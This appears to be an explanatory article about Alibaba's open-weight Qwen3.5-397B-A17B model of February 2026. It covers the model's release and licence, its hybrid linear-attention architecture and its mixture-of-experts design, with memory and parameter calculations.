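# Qwen3.5-397B-A17B: Alibaba's open-weight multimodal model of February 2026

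## What did Alibaba release in February 2026?

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is a large language model from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. It takes in text, images and video and produces text, and Alibaba designed it to carry out tasks with software tools as well as answer questions. The company released it on 16 February 2026, the eve of the Lunar New Year, both as files that anyone can download and run and as a paid service called Qwen3.5-Plus, which runs on Alibaba's own computers. Alibaba has since released stronger Qwen models.

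Alibaba released the model on 16 February 2026, the date given in both its corporate announcement (Alibaba, 2026) and Qwen's release entry in the project's repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that keeps reference pages on AI models, found 15, 16 and 17 February in different places and pointed out that the launch post gives only the month. The 15th probably comes from the hosted model's version label, 2026-02-15.

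Alibaba marketed the model as one for agents, meaning AI systems that act as well as talk. Baptista's Reuters report on the launch, *Alibaba unveils new Qwen3.5 model for ‘agentic AI era’*, quoted the company as saying it had built Qwen3.5 "for the agentic AI era". The intended uses listed in Alibaba's announcement include operating phones and computers through their screens, analysing videos up to two hours long, and turning a hand-drawn sketch of an interface into working code. Its main argument was that most teams already have models that are capable enough but hold back because running them costs too much, so a cheaper model of the same quality would turn pilot projects into products. According to Baptista, Alibaba also wanted more users for its Qwen chatbot app in China, where ByteDance's Doubao had the largest following and several rivals had just launched models.

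### The terms needed to follow the announcement

A language model is a program that continues a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or, in models that accept images, patches of an image. It calculates a probability for every possible next text token, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Qwen3.5 has a fixed vocabulary of about 250,000 text tokens. It accepts image patches as input but outputs only text.

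The numbers used in that calculation are the model's parameters, or weights. Training starts with more or less random values and adjusts them a little at a time, over trillions of tokens, so that the model's predictions move closer to the training material. The parameters then stay fixed and can be saved in a file, so anyone with that file and some fairly standard code to run it has the model. A developer who publishes the file has released open weights.

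The downloadable Qwen3.5 has a context window of 262,144 tokens, or very roughly 200,000 English words. This is the most text the model can take into account at once, including both the user's input and the model's output so far.

Thinking mode uses up some of that space because the model writes out its reasoning, set off by markers, before the answer. In the sample code on the model card, the page of specifications and instructions that accompanies the download, Qwen allows up to 81,920 output tokens per question with thinking on and 32,768 with it off. Users who leave the mode on generally wait longer and pay for more tokens, in the hope of a better answer on hard problems.

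An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. In one example in the card, Qwen gives the model access to the files in a desktop folder and tells it to tidy the folder. The model produces only text, so it cannot move a file itself. Instead, it writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to list the folder's contents. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes its next request. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply instead. Every step adds tokens, which is one reason agent builders care about long context windows and cheap tokens. Qwen advises users who run short of memory to shrink the window, but to keep at least 128,000 tokens.

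### Reading the name

In the name Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Qwen (short for Tongyi Qianwen) is the model family and 3.5 is the generation. The model has 397 billion parameters in total (397B), of which 17 billion are active (A17B), meaning they are used to process any one token. The active count is smaller because the model uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks.

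The name omits "VL", which earlier Qwen names used for models that handle vision and language, and "Instruct" and "Thinking", which showed whether a model wrote out its reasoning. The labels are unnecessary because Qwen3.5 is a single model that handles both vision and language and can answer with or without written reasoning.

### To download or to rent

The official weights are on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, and on ModelScope, which Qwen recommends to people who cannot reach Hugging Face. Alibaba's announcement also lists GitHub as a source for the model, but the repository there mainly holds documentation and links. Developers can call the hosted version from their own programs through Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio. People could also try the model in a browser on Qwen Chat.

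| | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | The weights, as files | Access to a service |
| Context window | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 | 1 million tokens by default |
| Tools | The user connects them | Web search and a code interpreter built in |
| Terms | Apache 2.0 licence | Closed weights, paid for by use |

The difference in context length is smaller than it looks, because someone running the downloaded model can also reach about a million tokens by changing a few settings. The settings turn on YaRN, a technique that stretches the way the model encodes each token's position. The common open-source programs for running models apply the same stretch to every input, however short, and Qwen warns that this may hurt results on shorter texts. Qwen therefore recommends YaRN only to people who need it, and a smaller stretch where that is enough, such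 as a factor of two instead of four for inputs of around 524,000 tokens.

The downloadable model can call tools, as in the desktop example, but its user has to provide them and the software that runs them. With Qwen3.5-Plus, Alibaba supplies a search engine and a code interpreter, which runs code the model has written and returns the output. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the English copy of the launch post, also lists "adaptive tool use" for Qwen3.5-Plus, meaning that the model chooses when to use a tool. On Qwen Chat, this was the "Auto" setting, alongside "Thinking" for hard problems and "Fast" for immediate answers without written reasoning.

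Qwen3.5-Plus is best described as the open model with a service around it, though Alibaba's own wording has caused some confusion. The corporate announcement describes the open model as "also named" Qwen3.5-Plus, and Caixin Global (2026) listed the launch under the Plus name. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*, an entry in that research group's model database, classifies Plus as a closed-weights model. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, a note by the software developer Simon Willison from the day after the launch, counted two models, one open and one proprietary, and found the naming "a little confusing". Willison also quoted Junyang Lin, a Qwen researcher, who explained that Plus is a hosted version of the 397B model with longer context, search and the code interpreter added. The model card describes it the same way. However, outsiders cannot check that the weights on Alibaba's servers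 match the published ones exactly, and a test of Plus with its tools switched on measures those tools as well as the model.

Users can also rent the open model from companies other than Alibaba, which may host its weights. Some did so at once. Willison, for example, tried the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to such hosts.

### What the licence allows and what Alibaba kept back

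The open weights come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The card's text does not state this, but SemiAnalysis confirmed it from the licence file that accompanies the weights. Anyone may use, copy, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, without paying or asking permission. People who redistribute it must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed, but they do not have to publish their improvements. The licence also covers any of the contributors' patents that the released work necessarily uses, though users lose this right if they sue over patents in that work. It grants no right to trade under the Qwen name and offers no warranty.

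The permission is also irrevocable, so Alibaba cannot withdraw people's rights to copies of the weights they already have. It can still change or retire Qwen3.5-Plus at any time.

Other firms used these rights within a day. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) dates its own version of the model to 17 February. It compressed the weights to take up less memory and offered the result for commercial and non-commercial use. Unsloth, which makes tools for running models on one's own hardware, released another adaptation, *Qwen3.5 397B A17B GGUF*, again under Apache 2.0. Willison found Unsloth versions ranging from 94.2 to 462 gigabytes. The original takes up 807 gigabytes, about what one would expect from 397 billion parameters at two bytes each.

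That size limits who can run the model in practice. Qwen's standard instructions are for running it across eight GPUs, the specialised processors that do most AI computing. VentureBeat told corporate buyers that a model they can "run, own, and control" now competes with the ones they have to rent. That is a fair point for companies that have a server room or the budget to rent one. Someone with a laptop has the same legal rights to the model but will end up using a hosted copy.

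Alibaba did not publish the training data or training code. Its announcement uses the term "open-sourcing" for Qwen3.5, while the launch post uses the more exact "open-weight". *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data, the methods and the vision encoder (the component that turns images into something the language model can process) as undisclosed. That is a little harsh on the methods, since the launch post outlines how the training worked, though in far too little detail for anyone to repeat it. Outsiders can use the weights to run, adapt, probe and further train the model, but without the data they cannot rebuild it or check whether the training material contains questions from the tests on which Alibaba reports its scores.

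### The models it grew out of

Qwen3.5 combined several model lines that Alibaba had kept separate. In April 2025 the company released Qwen3, a family of open text models with a thinking mode that users could switch on or off by typing a short command into the conversation. In July 2025 it split the updated models into Instruct and Thinking versions. Another line, Qwen3-VL, handled images. The largest model, Qwen3-Max, stayed closed. According to Alibaba Cloud's September 2025 post *Qwen3-Max*, the model has over a trillion parameters and is available only through Alibaba's API and Qwen Chat.

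The design came from a fourth model, Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba also released in September 2025. It has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and a new architecture meant to process long inputs more efficiently. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* ends with a plan to refine that architecture "to develop Qwen3.5". Five months later, the team had scaled it up to a model with roughly five times as many total parameters.

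Qwen3.5 reunited the thinking and non-thinking versions, in effect returning to the arrangement of April 2025. Thinking is on by default, and developers turn it off with a setting in their code rather than with the typed commands used then. The merger of text and vision was newer. The main Qwen model now handles images and video itself, so developers no longer have to choose between the best text model and one that accepts images. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, called Qwen3.5 the first open-weight Qwen model with native vision input, although Qwen3-VL also had open weights and accepted images. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* (2026), a community article on the site, noted that the 397B model was the only size available on the first day. Smaller ones followed from 24 February.

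### What Alibaba has put in writing

The official record is short for a model of this size. It consists of the launch post, the announcement, the GitHub page, the model card and the technical settings file that comes with the weights. The post and the card contain the same tables of scores, with some differences. On SLAKE, a test with questions about medical images, the post lists a score of 54.7 for the older Qwen3-VL, while the card lists 72.5. On PMC-VQA, another medical test, the post lists 41.2 and the card 56.1. Qwen3.5's own scores are the same in both documents, so its lead over Qwen3-VL on these two tests is much larger in the post.

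Developers normally explain such things in a technical report, along with the data, the training stages and the experiments behind the design. Qwen3 had one, and in the Qwen3.5 launch post Alibaba promised further results in an "upcoming technical report". SemiAnalysis found no such report, so it had to assemble its description of the architecture from the launch post, the model card and the settings file.

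There was still no sign of a technical report for Qwen3.5 late in the year. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), published in November, cites full reports for the rival Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, but only the February post for Qwen3.5. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), from the same month, also cites the post, as last accessed in July. The similarly named *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model, Qwen3.5-Omni, which Alibaba brought out in April without releasing its weights.

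## How does the model handle long inputs without slowing down?

Qwen3.5 does slow down on long inputs, but far less than a model of the usual design would. It passes every token through 60 layers, each of which first brings in information from earlier tokens and then processes the token on its own. In most language models, every layer uses all the earlier tokens directly, so each new token takes more work than the one before. Only 15 of Qwen3.5's layers do that, while the other 45 keep a fixed-size running summary of the earlier tokens.

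### What full attention costs

The 15 layers that use every token so far have full attention. Each of these layers computes three shorter lists from the numbers that represent a token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what would be relevant to the token, the key describes what the token contains, and the value holds the information to pass on. The layer scores every token so far by multiplying its key with the current query entry by entry and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer's output is the weighted average of the values. If a contract names the tenant on page 2 and mentions "the tenant" on page 90, a layer can put nearly all the weight on page 2 and bring the name forward almost unchanged.

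The drawback is that the 1,000th token needs 1,000 comparisons and the 100,000th needs 100,000. The total work grows with the square of the input's length, so twice as much text needs about four times as many comparisons.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recalculating them for each new token. But the cache grows with every token, and the processor has to read all of it to produce the next one. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a Qwen Team paper on a later model, explains that attention calculations account for most of the work of reading a long prompt, while moving data in and out of memory accounts for most of the work of writing the answer.

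### From a growing cache to a fixed matrix

Linear attention avoids the cache by leaving out softmax. If the layer uses the raw scores as weights, its output is a sum with one term per earlier token: that token's value, multiplied by the match between its key and the current query. The query is the same in every term, so one can take it outside the sum. What remains inside depends only on past tokens, and the layer can keep it as a running total and throw the individual keys and values away. The total is a matrix, S:

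Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

output = Sₜqₜ

Here t counts the tokens, and q, k and v are the query, key and value. The product vₜkₜᵀ is a grid of every value entry multiplied by every key entry. In Qwen3.5's linear layers, keys and values have 128 entries each, so S is a 128 × 128 grid whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million. Each layer keeps 64 of these grids, one for each of its "heads", which store different things.

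Plain addition works poorly as a memory because it mixes values stored under the same key. Suppose keys and values are single numbers, and the key is 1. Storing the value 3 makes S equal to 3. Storing 5 under the same key makes S equal to 8, so a query for that key returns 8 instead of either stored value.

Different keys can interfere too if they overlap, because a query for one also returns part of what the layer stored under the other. Only perpendicular keys avoid this, and a grid of this size has room for at most 128 of them. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024), which introduced the method Qwen3.5 uses, calls the result of overfilling such a memory "memory collisions".

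The delta rule deals with the first problem. Before writing, the layer checks what the matrix already returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The number βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to apply. With β = 1, the example now gives the correct result. The first write stores 3. At the second write, the matrix already returns 3, so the layer adds 5 − 3 = 2 and a query returns 5. Each update is also one step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, applied to the error in the memory, so in a sense the model trains a small network on the input while processing it.

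The delta rule corrects one entry at a time, which is too slow when a document changes subject and most of the memory becomes useless at once. Gated DeltaNet therefore adds a gate, αₜ, also between 0 and 1, that shrinks everything already in the matrix before the new write:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The readout is still Sₜqₜ, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. With α = β = 1, the example gives 3 × (1 − 1) + 5 = 5, as before. If the memory also holds a 7 under a second, perpendicular key, that value stays at 7 after the write when α = 1, falls to 6.3 when α = 0.9, and becomes 0 when α = 0. The layer computes new values of α and β from each token, so the model can learn during training when to keep its memory and when to clear it.

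To test what each part contributes, Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and had them find one fact hidden in a longer text. DeltaNet has only the delta rule, while Mamba2, another linear design, has only the gate. The table shows the percentage of facts each model retrieved.

| Hidden fact and length of text | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass key in repetitive filler, 8,000 tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
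| Number in real essays, 4,000 tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long identifier in real essays, 4,000 tokens | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

When a pass key is hidden in repetitive filler, the memory has little else to store. DeltaNet, which has no gate, does best here, while Mamba2's decay only makes it lose the key. Real essays fill the memory with other material, which DeltaNet cannot clear. Gated DeltaNet combines the two methods and does well on both kinds of text, but at 8,000 tokens, twice the length used in training, it found the number in the essays only 29.6% of the time.

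Yang and colleagues developed an algorithm that trains this kind of memory quickly, even though it changes with every token. The algorithm processes tokens in blocks, so it doesn't have to finish each token's update before starting the next. It mostly uses large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. With the gate added, training is almost as fast as with DeltaNet.

In Gated DeltaNet, a single number, β, controls both how much old content the layer erases and how much new content it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), published three months after Qwen3.5, uses a separate gate for each. In a comparison at 1.3 billion parameters, a version that tied the gates together did worse on every measure, though the figures come from single training runs.

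### Why every fourth layer keeps full attention

According to Qwen's model card, the model has 15 identical blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. The smaller Qwen3.5 models follow the same pattern. *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 DeltaNet and 6 attention layers in the 0.8B and 2B models, and 24 and 8 in the 4B and 9B models.

The model includes full-attention layers because a fixed memory loses details. Yang and colleagues compared 1.3-billion-parameter models on six tasks of finding facts in real documents, with inputs of at most 2,000 tokens. A model made entirely of Gated DeltaNet layers averaged 30.6%, while one with full attention throughout averaged 37.0%. On one task, the scores were 23.7% and 52.2%. A model that combined Gated DeltaNet with attention over a limited window of recent tokens averaged 39.0%.

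In the post introducing Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5's forerunner, Alibaba Cloud described linear attention as "fast but weak at recall" and standard attention as compute-heavy and slow. It reported that a 3:1 mix of the two consistently did better than either alone, but gave no figures.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the ratio of linear to full attention layers in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. They trained 72 models, with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, using six kinds of linear attention. Some models were purely linear, and the rest had between 3 and 24 linear layers for each full one. The ratio hardly affected general language ability, but recall improved as the share of full attention rose. They recommended a ratio between 3:1 and 6:1, and Qwen3.5 is at the end of that range with the most full attention. The linear layer that performed best on its own did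 not always make the best hybrid, so tests of Gated DeltaNet by itself are only a rough guide to how it works in Qwen3.5.

Wang and colleagues did not test any mix with more full attention than 3:1, except a model with only full attention. The developers of Kimi Linear, a hybrid model that uses a close relative of Gated DeltaNet, did test such a mix. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives their results as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It was 5.65 at 3:1, 5.66 at 1:1, 5.70 at 7:1 and 5.77 with full attention only, so using three linear layers per full-attention layer instead of one did not worsen perplexity. However, perplexity is a poor measure of recall, the ability most at risk.

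*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, published by Alibaba in August 2026, compares three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model based on the Qwen3.5 architecture. The Qwen team trained each on 480 billion tokens. One version used full attention in all layers. The other two used it in every fourth layer. In the remaining layers, one of these hybrids used Gated DeltaNet and the other used sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 128 tokens. Across nine benchmarks, the full-attention model averaged 49.87, the sliding-window hybrid 51.15 and the DeltaNet hybrid 53.81. The DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine, including mathematics (53.98 to 49.40), and lost on one of the two coding tests.

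So the more efficient design also performed better, at least at that size. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, languages and code, though, and none tests long documents. The team writes that the regular full-attention layers matter particularly for long inputs, but the comparison includes no numbers on this and does not vary the 3:1 ratio.

The fixed memory also has a practical drawback. A DeltaNet matrix blends all the tokens together, so individual tokens can't be deleted from it. Some methods save space by deleting unimportant tokens from the KV cache. *TokenGate* (2026) applies one such method to the 2B model, but can do so only in the full-attention layers.

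### How much memory the layout saves

The size of the KV cache follows from the figures on the model card. Each full-attention layer has 32 heads that produce queries but only two that produce keys and values, each with 256 entries. The cache therefore needs, for every token:

15 layers × 2 heads × 256 entries × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 30,720 bytes

That is about 31 kilobytes. The matrices in the 45 DeltaNet layers have 45 × 64 × 128 × 128 entries at 2 bytes each, so they take up about 94 megabytes however long the input is.

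| Tokens in context | KV cache in Qwen3.5 | KV cache if all 60 layers used full attention | DeltaNet matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1.0 GB | 4.0 GB | 0.09 GB |
| 262,144 | 8.1 GB | 32.2 GB | 0.09 GB |
| 1,010,000 | 31.0 GB | 124.1 GB | 0.09 GB |

The 24-gigabyte saving applies to each conversation that fills the 262,144-token window, because every conversation needs its own cache, while a server loads the 807 gigabytes of weights once and shares them among all its users. Fifty such conversations would take about 400 gigabytes of cache in Qwen3.5, compared with 1,600 with full attention throughout. Below about 1,000 tokens, the layout saves no memory because the DeltaNet matrices take up more room than the caches they replace.

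An older technique shrinks the cache even more. Each set of keys and values is shared by 16 query heads, so the cache is a sixteenth of the size it would be if every query head had its own. Without this sharing, Qwen3.5's cache would take up about 129 gigabytes per conversation at full length, even with its DeltaNet layers.

The amount of calculation still grows with input length, as Wang and colleagues point out for hybrids in general. For each new token, Qwen3.5's full-attention layers carry out about 246,000 multiplications per earlier token (15 layers × 32 heads × 256 entries × 2, once to compare keys and once to combine values). At 262,144 tokens, this comes to about 64 billion multiplications for every new token, while the rest of the model needs about 17 billion, roughly one per active parameter. Attention to earlier tokens becomes the larger share at about 70,000 tokens. With full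 attention in all 60 layers, this would happen at around 17,000 tokens.

### The gate on the full-attention layers

The full-attention layers also have an output gate, which standard attention layers lack. After a head averages the values, the layer multiplies every number in the result by a factor between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token. This gate is separate from the gate α that fades the DeltaNet memory.

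The gate lets a head contribute nothing. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head in an ordinary model has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Models tend to put the surplus on the first token, a pattern called the attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Qwen team, found that the first token received 46.7% of all attention in an ungated model with 15 billion parameters, and 4.8% with the gate. The average gate value was 0.116, so the gates blocked most of what the heads retrieved.

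Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants and found that a gate works best in this position, directly after the averaging. The gate raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8, and increased running time by less than 2%. It also made training steadier. In one experiment with a smaller model, training at a high learning rate failed unless the model had the gate. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate helps by preventing extremely large numbers inside the model, which cause rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. With the gate, the typical peak fell from 1,053 to 94.

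A second explanation is that the gate lets the layer represent more complicated relationships. Without it, the step in each head that produces the values and the step that processes the averaged result are both plain matrix multiplications, and two of those in a row can do no more than one. A gate between them prevents the two from being combined into a single multiplication.

### Long documents and the stretch to a million tokens

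At launch, Qwen reported results on two tests that ask questions about long documents. On AA-LCR, Qwen3.5 scored 68.7, level with Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking and behind Kimi K2.5 (70.0), Gemini 3 Pro (70.7), GPT-5.2 (72.7) and Claude Opus 4.5 (74.0). On LongBench v2 it scored 63.2, third of the six models, behind Gemini 3 Pro (68.2) and Claude Opus 4.5 (64.4) but ahead of Kimi K2.5 (61.0). Neither ranking deserves much weight, because GPT-5.2 came second on the first test and last on the second, with 54.5. At most, the scores suggest that a model with full attention in only a quarter of its layers can keep up with good models of early 2026. They don't isolate the effect of that design, because the models also differ in size and training.

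Alibaba Cloud tested Qwen3-Next, the forerunner of Qwen3.5, on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracing tasks at controlled lengths. It reported that Qwen3-Next scored higher at every length than a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with more full-attention layers, and higher than the much larger Qwen3-235B on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens.

Users of the open weights rely on YaRN for inputs longer than 262,144 tokens. The full-attention layers mark a token's position by rotating parts of its query and key through an angle that increases with the position, so the match between two tokens also depends on how far apart they are. Qwen3.5 rotates 64 of the 256 entries and leaves the rest without position information. Alibaba Cloud said the same choice in Qwen3-Next improved results on longer texts. Past the trained length, some of the angles did not occur in training. YaRN slows the rotation so that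 about four times as many positions fit within the range of angles used in training. The DeltaNet layers do not use this rotation, so YaRN does not change them.

Stretching the context window distorts the positions the model learned, and the output gate seems to help. Qiu and colleagues trained a gated and an ungated model to handle 32,000 tokens, then used YaRN to extend both to 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER and the ungated one 31.7. The gap was larger at 32,000 tokens, where the extension lowered the ungated model's score from 79.5 to 37.9 and the gated model's from 79.8 to 72.9. The researchers suspect that ungated models rely on the attention sink and cannot adjust it when the positions change, but they have no rigorous explanation.

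That experiment also shows why Qwen advises against turning YaRN on for short texts, since even the gated model lost seven points. Alibaba Cloud said it validated Qwen3-Next with YaRN at up to a million tokens, but the Qwen3.5 model card lists no score at that length.

Results for a later model with the same mix of layers give reason for caution. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen team tested a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that kept full attention in every fourth layer. On RULER, it scored 99.8 at up to 256,000 tokens and 90.1 between 512,000 and a million. On MRCR, it scored 94.2 at 256,000 tokens, 30.7 at 512,000 and 20.7 at a million. MRCR is harder because the model has to tell apart eight similar items hidden in the text, which is much more difficult than finding one unusual sentence. Qwen3.5 may do better or worse, so anyone who wants to give it a million tokens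 should first test it on their own kind of task.

### What other developers chose

Three other Chinese companies released large open-weight models in the three weeks before Qwen3.5, and "Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore", a Hugging Face community article on the launch, compares their designs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 both use multi-head latent attention, a technique from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It still attends to every earlier token but stores the keys and values in compressed form, so the cache grows more slowly. GLM-5 adds DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small component scores the earlier tokens using little compute, and the main attention step uses only the highest-scoring ones. MiniMax M2.5 uses ordinary full attention in every layer, which the article attributes to reliability.

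MiniMax's choice is the hardest to reconcile with the argument for Qwen3.5's design, because the company had already built hybrid models. Wang and colleagues cite those models, which have six or seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, as proof that hybrids work at 400 billion parameters. Moonshot also had a hybrid, Kimi Linear. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), it has roughly three linear layers for each latent-attention layer, much like Qwen3.5. But Moonshot did not use that layout for Kimi K2.5. So in February 2026, Alibaba used a hybrid in its main model, but MiniMax and Moonshot did not, even though both had working ones.

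Alibaba kept the same design from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post from the group behind the model-serving software SGLang. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an early preview of Qwen4 from August 2026, keeps the three DeltaNet layers in each block but replaces the full attention in the fourth with sparse attention, which selects about 2,000 earlier tokens for each new one. The Qwen team reports that, at a million tokens, this made the attention step 7.6 times as fast when reading the input and 4.9 times as fast when writing the answer.

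## How can a 397-billion-parameter model compute with only 17 billion?

Nearly all of Qwen3.5's parameters are in small subnetworks called experts. Each layer has 513 of them, and only 11 run for any one token. They run after the layer's DeltaNet or attention step. A conventional "dense" model instead has one large network at this point and uses all of it for every token.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

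Each token reaches a small component called the router as a list of 4,096 numbers. The router multiplies the list by a matrix to get one score for each of 512 experts, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only the ten experts with the highest probabilities run for that token. A 513th expert, called the shared expert, runs for every token, so it can handle whatever all tokens need.

Each expert consists of three matrices. Two of them each turn the 4,096 numbers into 1,024. The expert passes one of these shorter lists through a simple function, multiplies it by the other entry by entry, and uses the third matrix to get back to 4,096 numbers. The layer then combines the outputs, using a formula set out by Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, who ran experiments on this very model:

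y = Σ wᵢEᵢ(x) + g·Eₛ(x), where wᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of the ten highest p)

Here x is the token's list of numbers, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is its probability. Eₛ is the shared expert, and g is a factor that the layer computes from the token. Dividing by the sum makes the ten weights add up to one, which raises them a lot because the router spreads its probabilities thinly. Chen and Yao found that the top ten experts together received only 0.192 of the total probability on average, so an expert with a probability of 0.03 gets a weight of about 0.16.

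The choice of experts matters much more than their exact weights. Chen and Yao tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller, later model that runs 8 of 256 routed experts. Giving the chosen eight equal weights raised perplexity by 50%, while picking eight at random raised it to almost 18 times its original value.

### Why the router needs load balancing

Without balancing, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to do slightly better early in training receives more tokens, improves by training on them and so receives still more, while the others hardly improve at all. The model then stores 512 experts but uses only a handful. Uneven routing also wastes hardware, because servers usually spread the experts over several GPUs, and the others sit idle until the GPU with the busiest experts finishes.

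Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use during training. A common version multiplies the share of tokens each expert received by the average probability the router gave it, adds up these products and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. With four equally used experts, the penalty is 4 × (4 × ¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert receives every token with probability 1, the penalty is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. The model card does not specify which method Qwen used.

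Whatever the method, it kept almost every expert in use. Chen and Yao found that in the typical layer of Qwen3.5, only one of the 512 experts never ran. They describe the load as well balanced, whereas Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, call expert use in such models "highly non-uniform". Both descriptions fit the measurements, because Chen and Yao also report a Gini coefficient of 0.53, on a scale where 0 means equal use and 1 means that one expert does everything, so some experts are used far more than others.

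### Where the 397 and the 17 come from

The dimensions on Qwen's model card are enough to rebuild both numbers in the name. One expert has 3 × 4,096 × 1,024 = 12.6 million parameters. The rest of the sum looks like this, in billions:

| Part of the model | Calculation | Total | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12.6 million × 60 layers × 513 (total) or 11 (active) | 387.3 | 8.3 |
| DeltaNet layers | 45 × 118 million | 5.3 | 5.3 |
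| Full-attention layers | 15 × 105 million | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Input and output tables | 2 × 248,320 × 4,096 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Routers | 60 × 512 × 4,096 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | | 396.3 | 17.3 |

The sum assumes that the shared expert is as large as the others, that the model has separate tables for input and output tokens, and that both kinds of attention layer have a full-sized output gate. Chen and Yao's count of 8.305 billion active expert parameters matches the first row. The active total also includes the whole input table, although the model looks up only one row per token. Without that table, the total would be 16.3 billion.

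The table omits the vision encoder and a module for predicting several tokens ahead. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the vision encoder has about 0.4 billion parameters and the prediction module is about the size of one extra layer. An extra layer in Qwen3.5 would have about 6.6 billion parameters. Adding both parts to the table's total gives about 403 billion parameters, or 807 gigabytes at two bytes each, which matches the size of the download.

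More than half of the active parameters lie outside the experts, so running fewer experts per token would cut the 17 billion by less than half. Adding more experts to each layer would barely change the active count.

### How sparse is it compared with its rivals?

Qwen3.5 uses 4.3% of its parameters for each token, less than half the share that Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-235B-A22B used. It has 69% more parameters than that model but activates 23% fewer.

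| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |

MiniMax M2.5, with 10 billion active parameters, uses about the same share of its parameters as Qwen3.5, according to the Hugging Face community article on the launch. Qwen3.5's sparsity is therefore fairly typical of early 2026. Its low active count is more unusual, at about half that of the three larger models in the table. These figures leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which also differs between the models.

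### What sparsity saves

For each token, Qwen3.5 does about a twenty-third of the multiplications that a dense model with 397 billion parameters would need. To generate a token for a single user, the processor also reads less from memory, about 33 gigabytes of weights compared with almost 800 for the dense model. When the model is writing an answer, the reduction in memory reads usually matters more than the reduction in arithmetic.

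The model still needs enough memory for all its weights, since any token may use any expert. Leaving the experts on a disk is possible but very slow. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) describes running a compressed Qwen3-235B-A22B at 0.44 tokens per second, with its experts read from a solid-state drive as needed.

Serving many people at once changes the picture again. A server handles their requests in a batch and writes one token for each of them at every step. Each token calls on ten experts per layer, but different tokens call on different ones, and the server has to fetch every expert that at least one token needs. If all experts were equally likely and each token's choice independent, a batch of n tokens would use this many on average:

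512 × (1 − (1 − 10/512)ⁿ)

| Requests in the batch | Routed experts used per layer | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 33 GB | 33 GB |
| 8 | 75 | 130 GB | 16 GB |
| 32 | 240 | 379 GB | 12 GB |
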